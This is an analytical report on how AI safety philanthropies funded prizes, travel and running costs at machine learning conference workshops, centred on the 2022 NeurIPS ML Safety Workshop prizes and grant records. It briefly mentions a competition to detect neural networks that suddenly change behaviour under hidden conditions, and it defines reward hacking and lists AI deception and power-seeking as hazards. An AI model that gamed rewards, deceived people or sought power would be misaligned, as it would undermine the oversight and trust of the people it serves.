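# Prize money and sponsorship from AI safety funders at machine learning conference workshops

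## How machine learning workshops work and who pays for them

Since about 2017, philanthropies and nonprofits concerned with the risks of advanced AI have paid for best-paper awards, competition prizes, travel and running costs at machine learning conference workshops. The largest known example is $100,000 in paper prizes at one workshop in 2022. The money may have drawn in researchers who had never worked on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, but it may also have gone to people already doing that work who would have continued without it.

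### Conferences and their workshops

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences publish in journals. Reviewers judge full papers, and researchers whose papers are accepted come to present them. Three large general conferences meet every year: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) in December, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) in July and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) in spring. Computer vision has its own conferences, including CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) and ECCV (the European Conference on Computer Vision).

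A workshop is a smaller meeting on one subject that independent organisers run within the conference, usually just after the main programme. It has its own speakers, poster sessions and call for papers. Workshops last a day at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while CVPR's *Call for Workshop Proposals* sets half a day as the default. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended one popular workshop, the 2025 NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of how neural networks work inside.

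Organisers apply months ahead with a short proposal covering the topic, timetable and speakers, and most proposals are rejected. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) describe how they read all 247 proposals themselves and picked 44. They first rejected any with a visible weakness, such as an unconfirmed list of speakers, which left about 70. Then they compared proposals on similar topics and settled the rest over video calls, partly, they admit, by personal taste. NeurIPS (2026) recruited 353 reviewers and accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals. ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135, as many as its venue had rooms for. Safety is now a crowded subject, and the ICML chairs give "AI Safety" as their example of a topic too broad to set a proposal apart.

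Once organisers have a slot, they issue a call for papers. They deliberately set a lower bar than the main conference because workshops are meant for unfinished work. In *Workshop organization guide*, Rowan McAllister, who was involved in eleven workshops between 2019 and 2022, puts the usual acceptance rate at 50 to 90 percent. NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning they appear in no official proceedings, so authors can still publish the same work at a conference later. McAllister advises organisers to set their deadline after the main conference announces its decisions, so that people can submit papers it rejected. Some papers that compete for a workshop prize were therefore written before the prize was announced.

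The schedule also favours work that is already under way. On the 2026 schedules, the suggested deadline for workshop papers was five weeks after the workshop's acceptance at ICML and seven weeks after it at NeurIPS. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, gives dates almost nine weeks apart for ICLR. That is enough time to write up results or repair a rejected paper, but not much time to start a project in an unfamiliar field, run the experiments and write them up. Organisers who want a prize to prompt new work have to announce it well before the usual call for papers, or ask for something small.

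### What a workshop costs

NeurIPS promises each workshop a room, microphones, poster space, live streaming and five free registrations (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*). ICML offers much the same, and ICLR will give four free registrations in 2027. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML pays for speakers' travel, but both note that some past workshops found outside money for it. Organisers or their sponsors pay for catering, extra microphones and sponsors' tables.

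University and company laboratories pay for most authors' travel. Authors without that funding can apply to the conference for help. NeurIPS gives nearly 1,000 people free registration and up to a week in a hotel, but says it can't pay for flights on that scale.

So a workshop can run on no outside money at all, and McAllister tells new organisers as much. Sponsorship pays for the extras. The organisers of the AI for Math Workshop (2026), held at ICML, published an unusually clear list of what those are, as part of an appeal to sponsors:

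| Item | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| Travel grants, at least ten of $1,000 each | $10,000 |
| Prizes for a set of competition tasks | $8,000 |
| Paper awards | $6,000 |
| Refreshments at the poster sessions | $5,000 |
| Total, before a community dinner | about $29,000 |

Nearly half of this is prize money. The organisers asked sponsors for between $2,000 and $10,000 each. A sponsor could put its name on either the competition or the best-paper award for $7,000, or on both for $10,000. The appeal to sponsors opens with the chance to reach "top talents", which suggests that companies pay in order to recruit.

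Sponsorship money sometimes reaches workshops late or exceeds what they need. In November 2022, Toneva asked the NeurIPS office how to spend the rest of a sponsor's contribution on 10 to 15 extra workshop registrations, most of them for students (*buying extra workshop registrations*, 2022).

### Rules on sponsors and prizes

The conferences set few rules about workshop funding. ICML told the organisers of its 2025 workshops to arrange funding directly with sponsors, and said it could not take sponsors' money and pass it on to attendees. CVPR likewise requires workshop organisers to manage sponsorship and award money themselves. The 2026 guidance for workshop proposals at NeurIPS and ICLR has detailed rules on the number of organisers, conflicts of interest and the use of language models, but none on who may sponsor a workshop or how large a prize may be. Under these written rules, a philanthropy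 needs only the organisers' agreement to attach a very large prize to a workshop.

One of the conflict-of-interest rules affects who can win. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) bars organisers, and people with a personal conflict such as an organiser's doctoral students, from submitting papers to the organiser's workshop. ICLR has a milder rule, which asks organisers not to judge submissions from their own institution. AI safety was a small field a few years ago, and the likely organisers and winners often knew each other, so the difference between the two rules could decide who was eligible.

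In practice, the harder problem is where to keep the money. McAllister warns organisers that they can't hold sponsors' money in a personal account and that only some universities will hold it for them, usually for a fee. The simplest option, according to McAllister, is for the sponsor to pay the winners directly. Sponsors may also attach conditions. Some will pay only university researchers, for example, and some can't send money or hardware to certain countries. McAllister advises organisers to make every condition explicit beforehand and to refuse any sponsor who wants to be consulted before the organisers choose a winner. A nonprofit that both organises the workshop and holds the money avoids most of the paperwork, but it has to keep its own preferences out of the judging.

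### The usual size of a workshop prize

Many workshop awards carry little money or none. SafeAI, a safety workshop at the general AI conference AAAI in 2022, gave the winners of its *Best Paper Award* a certificate. The organisers shortlisted the papers with the best review scores, and the workshop chairs voted. The 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability offered $1,000, $500 and $250 for its top three papers. AI4Science, a workshop at the same conference, gave each winner $2,500 in computing credits from a company sponsor. The AI for Math Workshop budgets $1,500 for each of two best papers and $1,000 for each of three honourable mentions.

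Judging from these few cases, a normal best-paper award is worth between nothing and about $2,500. Even the Sejnowski-Hinton Prize, which is given by a whole conference for a paper from the past ten years that shaped the study of the brain, is worth $10,000, split among its authors, according to NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025). An award of $100,000 for papers at one workshop was therefore highly unusual, and it was more than three times the whole AI for Math budget.

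McAllister doubts that a prize smaller than the cost of the trip gives researchers any extra reason to submit papers, since they want to submit them anyway. McAllister also observes that well-funded laboratories often win, and would rather see the money spent on travel for students who need it. A rough calculation supports the doubt about incentives. The AI for Math Workshop received 172 papers in 2025. If as many compete for the $6,000 in paper awards, the average expected prize is about $35 per submission, which is too little to make anyone change research field. However, having a best paper award on a CV may be worth much more to a student than the prize money.

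McAllister makes an exception for competitions because they usually need prizes to attract interest. In a competition, teams submit entries for a set task and the organisers score them. Competitions are common at computer vision workshops and rare elsewhere. By McAllister's count, 54 percent of CVPR workshops ran or hosted one in 2021, compared with 2 percent at NeurIPS, which has a separate programme for competitions.

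### The safety funders

In this report, a safety funder is a philanthropy or nonprofit that gives money to reduce risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic one in this period. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, lasted only until those companies collapsed in November 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute have given smaller amounts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 survey of papers at the three main conferences, found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Those credits mostly reflect research funding, and the survey leaves out workshop papers, so they are weak evidence about prizes.

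The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, both organises events and helps fund them. It lists among its projects the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, a competition at the same conference to detect hidden functions in neural networks, three paper awards at ECCV 2022, and SafeBench, a $250,000 competition for new ways to measure AI risks.

Safety funders' money reaches workshops in four main forms. Paper prizes reward accepted papers, and competition prizes go to the teams with the best entries. Travel money helps people attend, which matters most for students and for researchers far from the venue. Money for running costs covers whatever the conference does not provide. A company that pays for the same things mainly wants to be seen by possible recruits, and it gets that whichever paper wins. A safety funder wants to change which problems researchers work on, so it matters a great deal who wins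 and what they would otherwise have worked on.

### Recognition, inducement and the counterfactual effect

A recognition prize rewards work that was already done or under way when the funder announced the prize. An inducement prize is meant to get people to do work they would not otherwise have done, so the funder announces it in advance. The same workshop prize can be either, depending on whether the winner had already started the work or did it because of the prize.

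Suppose a funder offers two $5,000 prizes for papers on finding hidden faults in neural networks. Ines wins one with a paper she had already finished and was looking to resubmit after a conference rejected it. Tomas, who works on image compression, wins the other. He had no plans to write about safety, but spent two months on his paper because of the prize. The funder has paid $10,000 for two good papers, but Ines would have written hers without the prize.

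The counterfactual effect of the money is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. In this example, the money produced one additional paper, which cost $10,000 rather than $5,000. More generally, if a funder pays a total of P to n winners, and a share s of them, like Ines, would have written the same paper anyway, each additional winning paper costs P / (n × (1 − s)). If s is 0.9, each additional paper costs ten times the average prize.

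That formula can understate or overstate what the money achieved. Someone else may have written a paper because of the prize and not won, so her work cost the funder nothing and no list of winners will include her. The money may even have helped Ines, if it paid for a trip on which she met her next collaborator. But Tomas took his two months from his research on compression, and if he goes back to it, AI safety will have gained a paper but no researcher.

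A newcomer is a researcher with no earlier published work, which can mean none on AI safety in general or none on the particular subject of the prize. These definitions can give very different counts, so it matters which one a claim uses. Newcomers do not necessarily take part because of the prize. If Ines is a first-year doctoral student writing her first safety paper, she is a newcomer by either definition, even if the prize had nothing to do with her writing it.

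The 2026 survey, which used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, found that safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Over the same years, the share of safety papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder fell from 5 of 9 to 150 of 954, so most of the growth came from papers without such a link. A workshop that gave out prizes during those years would therefore have had newcomers whether or not the prizes worked.

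## Grant records: prizes, workshop costs and travel

Outside 2022, the workshop grants in safety funders' published records are small. Open Philanthropy's four known grants for single workshops total $25,816, about a quarter of the $100,000 in paper prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop. It is unclear from the records who paid that $100,000.

The table lists known grants for workshops, prizes and travel to conferences in machine learning and related fields. Manifund is a website where donors fund small projects.

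| Date | Funder | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Stanford University | $6,771 | NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | ICLR | $3,500 | Best-paper awards at a workshop on trustworthy machine learning |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | ICLR | $3,000 | Workshop on security and safety in machine learning systems |
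| By June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS | $50,000 | Competition prizes |
| By June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Adversarial robustness prizes at ECCV | $30,000 | Three paper prizes |
| Undated, for 2022 events | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a robustness workshop, and competition prizes at NeurIPS |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $26,000 | A small workshop, and one researcher's attendance at three conferences |
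| June 2025 | Open Philanthropy | ICML | $12,545 | Workshop on technical AI governance |
| 2025 | Manifund | Evžen Wybitul | $1,300 | Travel to the same ICML workshop |
| Undated | Manifund | Max Kaufmann | about $1,600 | Travel to present a safety paper at ACM FAccT |

Adding up these amounts would give a misleading total, because the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy may both have listed the same prizes, and much of the CAIS grant probably went to the philosophy fellowship.

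### Early grants, 2017 to 2021

The earliest known grant went to Stanford for a workshop at NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called. Open Philanthropy gives the sum as $6,771 and notes that it updated the amount in June 2020. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists the same grant at $2,539. The lower figure is probably the original, although neither organisation explains the change. The discrepancy is a reason for some caution about exact figures for other grants, even though the sum here is small.

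In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave ICLR $3,500 for best-paper awards at "Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning", a workshop held online. Of the four grants for single workshops, this is the only one explicitly for prizes. The amount was ordinary for workshop awards. The grant dates from May, after authors had submitted their papers for that spring's conference, so unless the organisers had promised the awards earlier, the money can only have rewarded finished work.

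A year later Open Philanthropy gave ICLR another $3,000, this time for a workshop meant to bring together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety. It did not say how the organisers would spend the money.

All three workshops were at least partly about security, which includes studying how attackers can fool a machine learning system or extract data from it. Security researchers had their own reasons to study such attacks, so one could win an award at these workshops and count as a newcomer to AI safety without having changed what they worked on.

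### Who paid for the 2022 prizes

Three sets of prizes in 2022 were worth $180,000 together. The organisers of the NeurIPS workshop announced the largest set, with $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk from AI (*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, 2022). The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the same conference, had $50,000 in prizes. Contestants had to work out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under certain unknown conditions. The prizes at ECCV were $30,000 for three papers on adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

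In a June update on its first few months, the Future Fund (2022) listed the Trojan and ECCV prizes among its grants. Both grants came through regranting, the funding method its staff were then most excited about. The fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff checked these regrantors' proposals for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund kept the list of regrantors private, so outsiders can't tell who chose to fund these prizes or how well that person knew the organisers.

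The programme's regrantors had by then made 60 grants in AI, worth about $11 million, and the two prize grants made up less than 1 percent of that money. The programme also granted up to $490,000 to ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. That is roughly $4,900 a student if the course filled up, about as much as a good prize for a paper.

The update doesn't list the $100,000 for NeurIPS papers. This is only weak evidence that the Future Fund didn't pay it, because the update included only selected examples of grants made up to mid-June. The fund also named "tests of prizes" as a priority for the rest of the year, and publicity for the workshop reportedly described it as sponsored by FTX.

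Open Philanthropy's account overlaps with the Future Fund's. Open Philanthropy describes its $1,433,000 grant to CAIS as support for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for safety-related competitions at NeurIPS 2022. The workshop may well be the one at ECCV. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a safety competition at NeurIPS 2022, and its organisers reportedly thank Open Philanthropy for the prize fund in a later paper on the competition.

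The most likely explanation is that FTX collapsed between the promise and the payment. The Future Fund had approved the Trojan prizes by June, FTX went bankrupt in November, and NeurIPS ran from late November into early December. The bankruptcy also affected another of the fund's contests. Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the fund's staff had resigned and that the Worldview prizes, worth up to $1.5 million each, were now very unlikely to be paid. Beckstead suggested that entrants send their work to a similar contest that Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

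The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered at least $100,000, and up to $500,000, for ideas for benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Submissions were due to close in August 2023. When a reader asked why the competition's website was down, another commenter replied that the organisers had cancelled it, probably because they had lost the funding. A third asked whether the FTX news had affected it, which is plausible given the timing but remains a guess.

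Open Philanthropy probably paid for the Trojan prizes. The funder of the ECCV prizes is less clear. The Future Fund could still have paid when ECCV met in October, and Open Philanthropy mentions a robustness workshop without specifying whether it covered the prizes, the running costs or both. The evidence is thinnest for the $100,000 at NeurIPS. Open Philanthropy mentions prizes for "competitions", which might or might not include paper awards, and the evidence of FTX's involvement comes from the publicity. Either funder could have paid, or they could have split the amount. A bank record or a statement from CAIS would show who paid.

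Even if Open Philanthropy paid for all three sets of prizes, the prizes would make up only about 13 percent of its grant to CAIS. The other $1.25 million would have gone to the fellowship, the workshop's other costs and any further competitions. Open Philanthropy did not itemise the grant, but dividing the full sum by the number of winning papers would greatly overstate what each paper cost.

If Open Philanthropy was ready to pay whenever another funder dropped out, the Future Fund's offer may have changed little except whose money the winners received. The prizes could still have changed what people worked on, since contestants respond to the sum on offer and may not care who pays it.

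### Sponsors since 2022

The known workshop grants since 2022 are far smaller. The clearest example is a grant of $12,545 for a workshop on technical AI governance, meaning technical tools and analysis that help people regulate or oversee AI (Good Ventures, *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop*, 2025). Open Philanthropy chose it from responses to a public request for proposals. The stated aim was to get machine learning researchers and policy experts talking to each other. *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025) gives the programme for 19 July 2025 in Vancouver. The grant dates from June, which was too late to prompt many new papers, but it could still help authors attend.

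The workshop grant was the smallest of the ten grants from June 2025 listed in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*. The ten totaled $16.3 million, of which the workshop received less than 0.1%, and the next smallest grant was $195,000. The workshop grant was also modest for a workshop, at less than half of what the AI for Math Workshop planned to spend.

It is unclear how the money reached the people it was meant for. The recorded recipient is ICML, which does not pass sponsors' money on to attendees, but the workshop gave at least one author $1,000 for travel. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles money and administration for academic projects, was a partner in the workshop and may have made the payments. ICML also let workshops buy attendees' registrations in bulk, so some of the grant may have paid for those. The full grant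 would have covered $1,000 in travel for each of twelve people.

The workshop returned at ICML in 2026. Soder and Wei's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* argues that the field still lacks a regular venue of its own, but names no sponsor. *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), another workshop at the conference, was still advertising for sponsors after its organisers had decided which papers to accept and who would get travel support. It offered sponsors "PR benefits", which would appeal more to a company than to a philanthropy.

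AI safety funders have probably given more to workshops since 2022 than these few cases show. Organisers often name sponsors only on the workshop's own website, and a funder may pay a university or nonprofit under a grant title that doesn't mention the workshop.

### Travel grants

ICML's financial aid for 2026, much like that of NeurIPS, gave successful applicants free registration and seven nights in a hotel but no help with travel (ICML, 2026). The flight can be the largest cost for someone who lives far from the venue. Applicants had to use an account linked to their accepted papers, which suggests that the aid was mainly for authors.

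Wybitul, a student at ETH Zurich, had a paper at the 2025 technical AI governance workshop. Wybitul's *Retroactive* lists $550 for a student ticket, $1,200 for flights from Prague and $550 for accommodation. The workshop gave $1,000, and Manifund later paid the remaining $1,300. Wybitul was the paper's only author, so no laboratory funding was available and nobody else could have presented the work.

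Wybitul was a newcomer only by some definitions. This was a first conference for Wybitul, who was moving from technical AI safety to governance, but the Long-Term Future Fund had already supported Wybitul's earlier safety research and Manifund had paid for computing. Manifund's travel money can't have caused the trip, because Wybitul applied for it after deciding to go despite being short of money. The $1,000 from the workshop may have mattered more, if Wybitul knew about it before booking. The trip seems to have been useful, since Wybitul says conversations there helped shape plans for a doctorate.

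The other named travellers were also familiar with the subject. Open Philanthropy's *University of California Berkeley AI Alignment Workshop* describes a $26,000 gift, mainly for a small meeting on AI alignment and social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. The gift also let Jobst Heitzig, who co-organised the meeting, attend three related machine learning conferences. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant data, dates the gift to October 2023 in its entry *University of California, Berkeley — AI Alignment Workshop*. Open Philanthropy does not name the conferences or say how much of the money went on travel.

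Kaufmann's grant is a similar case. Longterm Wiki's *Travel grant to present AI safety paper at ACM FAccT* lists about $1,600 from Manifund for a trip to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Kaufmann also received three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund for alignment work, totaling $72,000. The trip may still have introduced someone in the audience to AI safety, since most people at FAccT work on other problems, but no grant record would include that person.

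The Long-Term Future Fund is the most obvious place for an individual to ask for travel money, but it has rarely paid for conference trips as such. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, a period in which it paid out $12.16 million to 327 grantees. In the public list, five grants were mainly for attending a conference or similar meeting:

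| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | An unnamed conference, with time to meet people in the effective altruism movement | $1,600 |
| July 2022 | Two cybersecurity conferences, DEF CON and Black Hat | $5,550 |
| October 2022 | Review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention | $3,500 |
| November 2022 | Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva | $1,500 |
| April 2023 | Symposium at Oxford on the safety of artificial general intelligence | $1,500 |

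These five grants total $13,650, about a tenth of one percent of what the fund paid out. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR do not appear in any of their records. The fund probably spent more than this on conference travel, because some larger grants also covered travel. One researcher, for example, received $150,000 for a year's stipend, travel and equipment. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022, so it also indirectly funded some of this travel.

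People who are early in their careers or considering a change of field can apply to the fund. Applicants for career support, which includes conference travel, should show a strong interest in a priority area such as AI risk. Past experience counts, as does an application that shows some familiarity with the field. A doctoral student who had read about AI safety but published nothing on it could therefore qualify.

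Only three people are known to have received money for research conferences, which is too few to estimate how many travel grants go to newcomers. Workshop travel grants are unlikely to recruit newcomers, though, because authors usually apply after their papers are accepted, so the money can't be why they wrote them. The grants could affect what authors do next, but finding out would require following recipients for several years.

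### What happens after a funder approves a grant

Recorded grants can exceed actual payments. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0 million in the same period, $840,000 more than it paid out. They also note that 52 grantees, with grants worth $1.41 million, asked to be left out of the public reports, so a count of newcomers based on those reports covers only some of the grantees.

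An organisation has good reason to apply with the project that funders will like best. If it would have paid for that project anyway, the grant frees its own money for something less appealing to them. Caleb Parikh, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, discusses this problem in connection with a workshop that an AI safety company wanted to hold in Japan. Partly for this reason and partly because of doubts about the company, Parikh treated the grant as only a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been, but did not claim that the figure was reliable.

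This is more of a concern for the CAIS grant than for the small workshop grants, because CAIS had several projects and money for one could free up money for another. Volunteers who run a single workshop usually have no other budget to shift money to, so the $3,500 for awards at ICLR in 2020 probably paid for awards that would otherwise have been smaller or absent.

The Future Fund looked at whether its money was reaching new people, though among project founders rather than paper authors. In early 2022 it accepted grant applications from the public for three weeks and received more than 1,700. Staff had hoped to hear from capable people outside their usual circles, but the Future Fund reported that most of the applications it found interesting came from people who already worked in its areas of interest or belonged to the effective altruism community. It rated this part of the experiment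 "worse than expected".

Some readers of the update thought the fund's conclusion was too strong. One doubted that three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a good proposal. Another, who already had links to effective altruism, had heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the call had closed. Their objections also apply to workshop prizes, since a call for papers is usually not open much longer than three weeks and a researcher in another field may not see it.

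Another reader suggested that the fund measure its effect by scoring every application and later comparing applicants who had just passed the cut-off with those who had just missed it. The two groups would have been almost equally promising when they applied, so any later difference would be mostly due to the money. The fund could also approve some borderline applications at random. Either method would suit travel grants, where applicants usually ask for more money than is available, but the funder would have to keep track of the people it rejected. The Future Fund collapsed about five months after the suggestion, and no safety funder is known to have tried either method with workshop travel.

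## The 2022 paper prizes at NeurIPS and ECCV

Ten papers won best-paper awards at the 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop. Five can be identified, and two of those came from teams with no known earlier publications on AI safety. One of these teams had already written up its work by July, when the organisers announced the prizes.

### The workshop

CAIS, whose director was Dan Hendrycks, ran the workshop online on 9 December 2022. In *ML Safety*, Hendrycks mentions a recent doctorate from Berkeley and support from Open Philanthropy's fellowship for AI researchers, so a safety funder had been paying for the organiser's research before the prizes were offered.

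NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals that year, a far higher share than in 2026. It held 15 of the accepted workshops, including this one, on a separate online day. Authors therefore didn't have to pay for flights or hotels, so students without travel money could take part. The panelists were the academics Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, and the recording is on SlidesLive as *Panel Discussion*.

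The organisers took their subjects from an earlier research agenda. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had described four problems that they considered ready for research:

- Robustness: building systems that withstand unusual situations and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring: detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour, which includes studying how a model works inside.
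- Alignment: building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and act on them safely.
- Systemic safety: using machine learning against wider risks, such as cyberattacks or bad decisions by political leaders.

Many researchers were already working on parts of this list for reasons unrelated to advanced AI, so they could submit papers without changing their research subject. One paper at the workshop tested whether attackers could fool language models that detect malware. Another proposed a better formula for predicting how a model's performance improves with size. A third traced the parts of a language model that work out the indirect object of a sentence.

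The organisers believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk, though people worried about long-term risks had organised workshops before. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes one at ICLR that was meant to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Its programme included problems like fairness alongside reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The new part in 2022 was that the organisers asked authors to write about existential risk and offered to pay them for it.

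### Two pots of $50,000

The first prize pool was for the best papers. The second was for papers with an x-risk analysis, a passage on how the work relates to existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control). Authors had to explain the connection adequately and engage with existing arguments for existential risk or existing strategies for reducing it.

The ML Safety Newsletter, which CAIS publishes, described the second pot a little more loosely, as money for papers that discussed reducing "catastrophic or existential risks". Under that wording, an author could qualify by discussing how to reduce the risk of a cyberattack that kills thousands of people, without mentioning human extinction. The announcement did not rule out one paper winning from both pots.

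The best figures on the number of papers come from *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, a blog post by AE Studio, a software company that was one of the winners. According to the post, the workshop accepted more than 100 papers and gave ten of them best-paper awards. An even split of the first pot would give each paper $5,000, about twice the top of the usual range for a workshop award, but no winner seems to have published the actual sum. CAIS does not appear to have published the number of x-risk awards or the winners' names, so half of the money can't be traced to its recipients.

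The number of submissions is also unknown. If the organisers accepted between 50 and 90 percent of papers, which McAllister gives as the usual range for workshops, they received between 110 and 200, or a few more. Prizes from both pots would then have averaged roughly $500 to $900 per submission, compared with about $35 at the AI for Math Workshop. The awards were unusually large, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru publicly criticised their size.

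Even so, $500 to $900 is very little for changing research field. If Tomas, the image compression researcher in the earlier example, had a one in ten chance of a $5,000 award, his two months of work would have earned him an expected $250 a month. Writing an x-risk analysis paid much better for the time it took. If 50 authors had written one and the organisers had shared the second pot equally, each would have received $1,000 for a few pages of text.

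### What went into an x-risk analysis

A guide to writing one already existed. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, published it in June, a month before the organisers announced the prizes. They start from a formula that safety engineers use in other industries:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it can harm them. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by switching to less dangerous chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, so authors don't need to assign numbers to them.

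The workshop's four areas fit into this formula. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment research reduces the hazard from the AI system itself. Systemic safety can reduce all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight hazards from future AI that an author might address, including the use of AI as a weapon, deception by AI systems, systems that seek power, and a gradual loss of human know-how as people hand more work to machines.

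Hendrycks and Mazeika also count reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 percent reliability is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. For most products, further reliability eventually isn't worth the cost, but they argue that this never happens when humanity could not recover from the failure. An author could use this argument to claim long-term value for a modest improvement in robustness, but it would be hard to show that the method will still work on systems far more capable than today's.

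Authors did not have to name a particular catastrophe their work would prevent. Hendrycks and Mazeika call that demand simplistic, because accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes. Authors can instead point to indirect effects, such as making safety features cheaper or improving an organisation's attitude to safety. This is sensible risk analysis but an awkward prize rule, because almost any paper on robustness or monitoring has some indirect connection to existential risk, and judges would have had to decide how strong a connection was "adequate".

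The last part of the guide covers general capabilities, which are abilities such as reasoning and planning that make an AI system more powerful overall. A method that makes a system safer may also make it more capable, and so speed the development of dangerous systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika want authors to show that their work improves safety more than capabilities.

They turned all this into the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire with seven written questions and eight checkboxes. In one written answer, the author describes a future scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life. In another, the author plays devil's advocate and describes how the same work could hasten a catastrophe. The checkboxes cover possible weaknesses, such as results that rest on strong theoretical assumptions or methods that depend on people being reliable. The guide includes five completed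 sheets that new authors could use as models.

The prize announcement did not require the sheet, but at least one winning team attached it. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), Betty Li Hou and Brian Patrick Green proposed a way to think about AI and human values at the level of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. They concede on their sheet that a fuller framework could also help someone direct AI towards bad ends more thoroughly, but answer that the nations likely to do this seem to understand it already, so the framework mostly helps everyone else. This addresses the question, but it depends on a guess about what hostile governments know.

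*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a more specific example from the same autumn, is about training AI systems on feedback from people with different areas of expertise. The research is a form of reward modelling, in which developers train a model to predict what people will approve of and use its predictions to train another system. In the paper's sheet, the authors accept that reward modelling has already made AI more capable, that improving it further could hasten existential risk, and that it may let people with less expertise train powerful systems for harmful purposes. Readers who had never considered that safety research could carry such risks could learn from that answer, and perhaps so could an author who had to write it.

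*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering what happens inside language models, still used the sheet a year later. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, so this isn't evidence that the practice spread to researchers outside CAIS's circle.

### Nine weeks from announcement to deadline

The organisers announced the prizes on 26 July and set a deadline of 30 September, just over nine weeks later. This was about two weeks longer than the usual time between a NeurIPS workshop's acceptance and its paper deadline. A team that heard about the prizes that day and already had the skills and computing power could have run a small project.

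Some people heard about the workshop much later. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised it in the same issue as the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, which the fund announced on 23 September, so readers who learned of the workshop there had at most a week to submit. They could also choose from four contests besides these two, and some of the four offered several times as much money.

The deadline suited people like Ines, who had a paper that a conference had rejected. NeurIPS had sent out its main conference decisions about two weeks earlier, which left plenty of time to add an x-risk analysis and resubmit.

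The two prize pots therefore offered quite different incentives. With so little time, the best-paper money could only be a recognition prize for most authors. The x-risk money worked as an inducement prize, but only for the analysis, since the research in the rest of the paper could be the same as before.

Paying for analyses might still have been a good use of the money. Authors had to read some of the existing arguments to engage with them, and a machine learning researcher who had never read about existential risk might have formed a new opinion about which problems matter. The organisers linked to an overview of open problems to help with this. If even a few authors later chose different projects, those projects could be worth more than the analyses.

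However, the rule gave an advantage to people who already knew the arguments. A doctoral student in an AI safety group could write a good analysis from memory, while an outsider had to learn unfamiliar terms and would probably still write a weaker one. An author who found the idea unconvincing could also write the expected paragraphs, collect the money and forget about it. It is impossible to tell whether the analyses changed anyone's mind without knowing who wrote them and what those people worked on afterwards, and the list of x-risk winners is missing.

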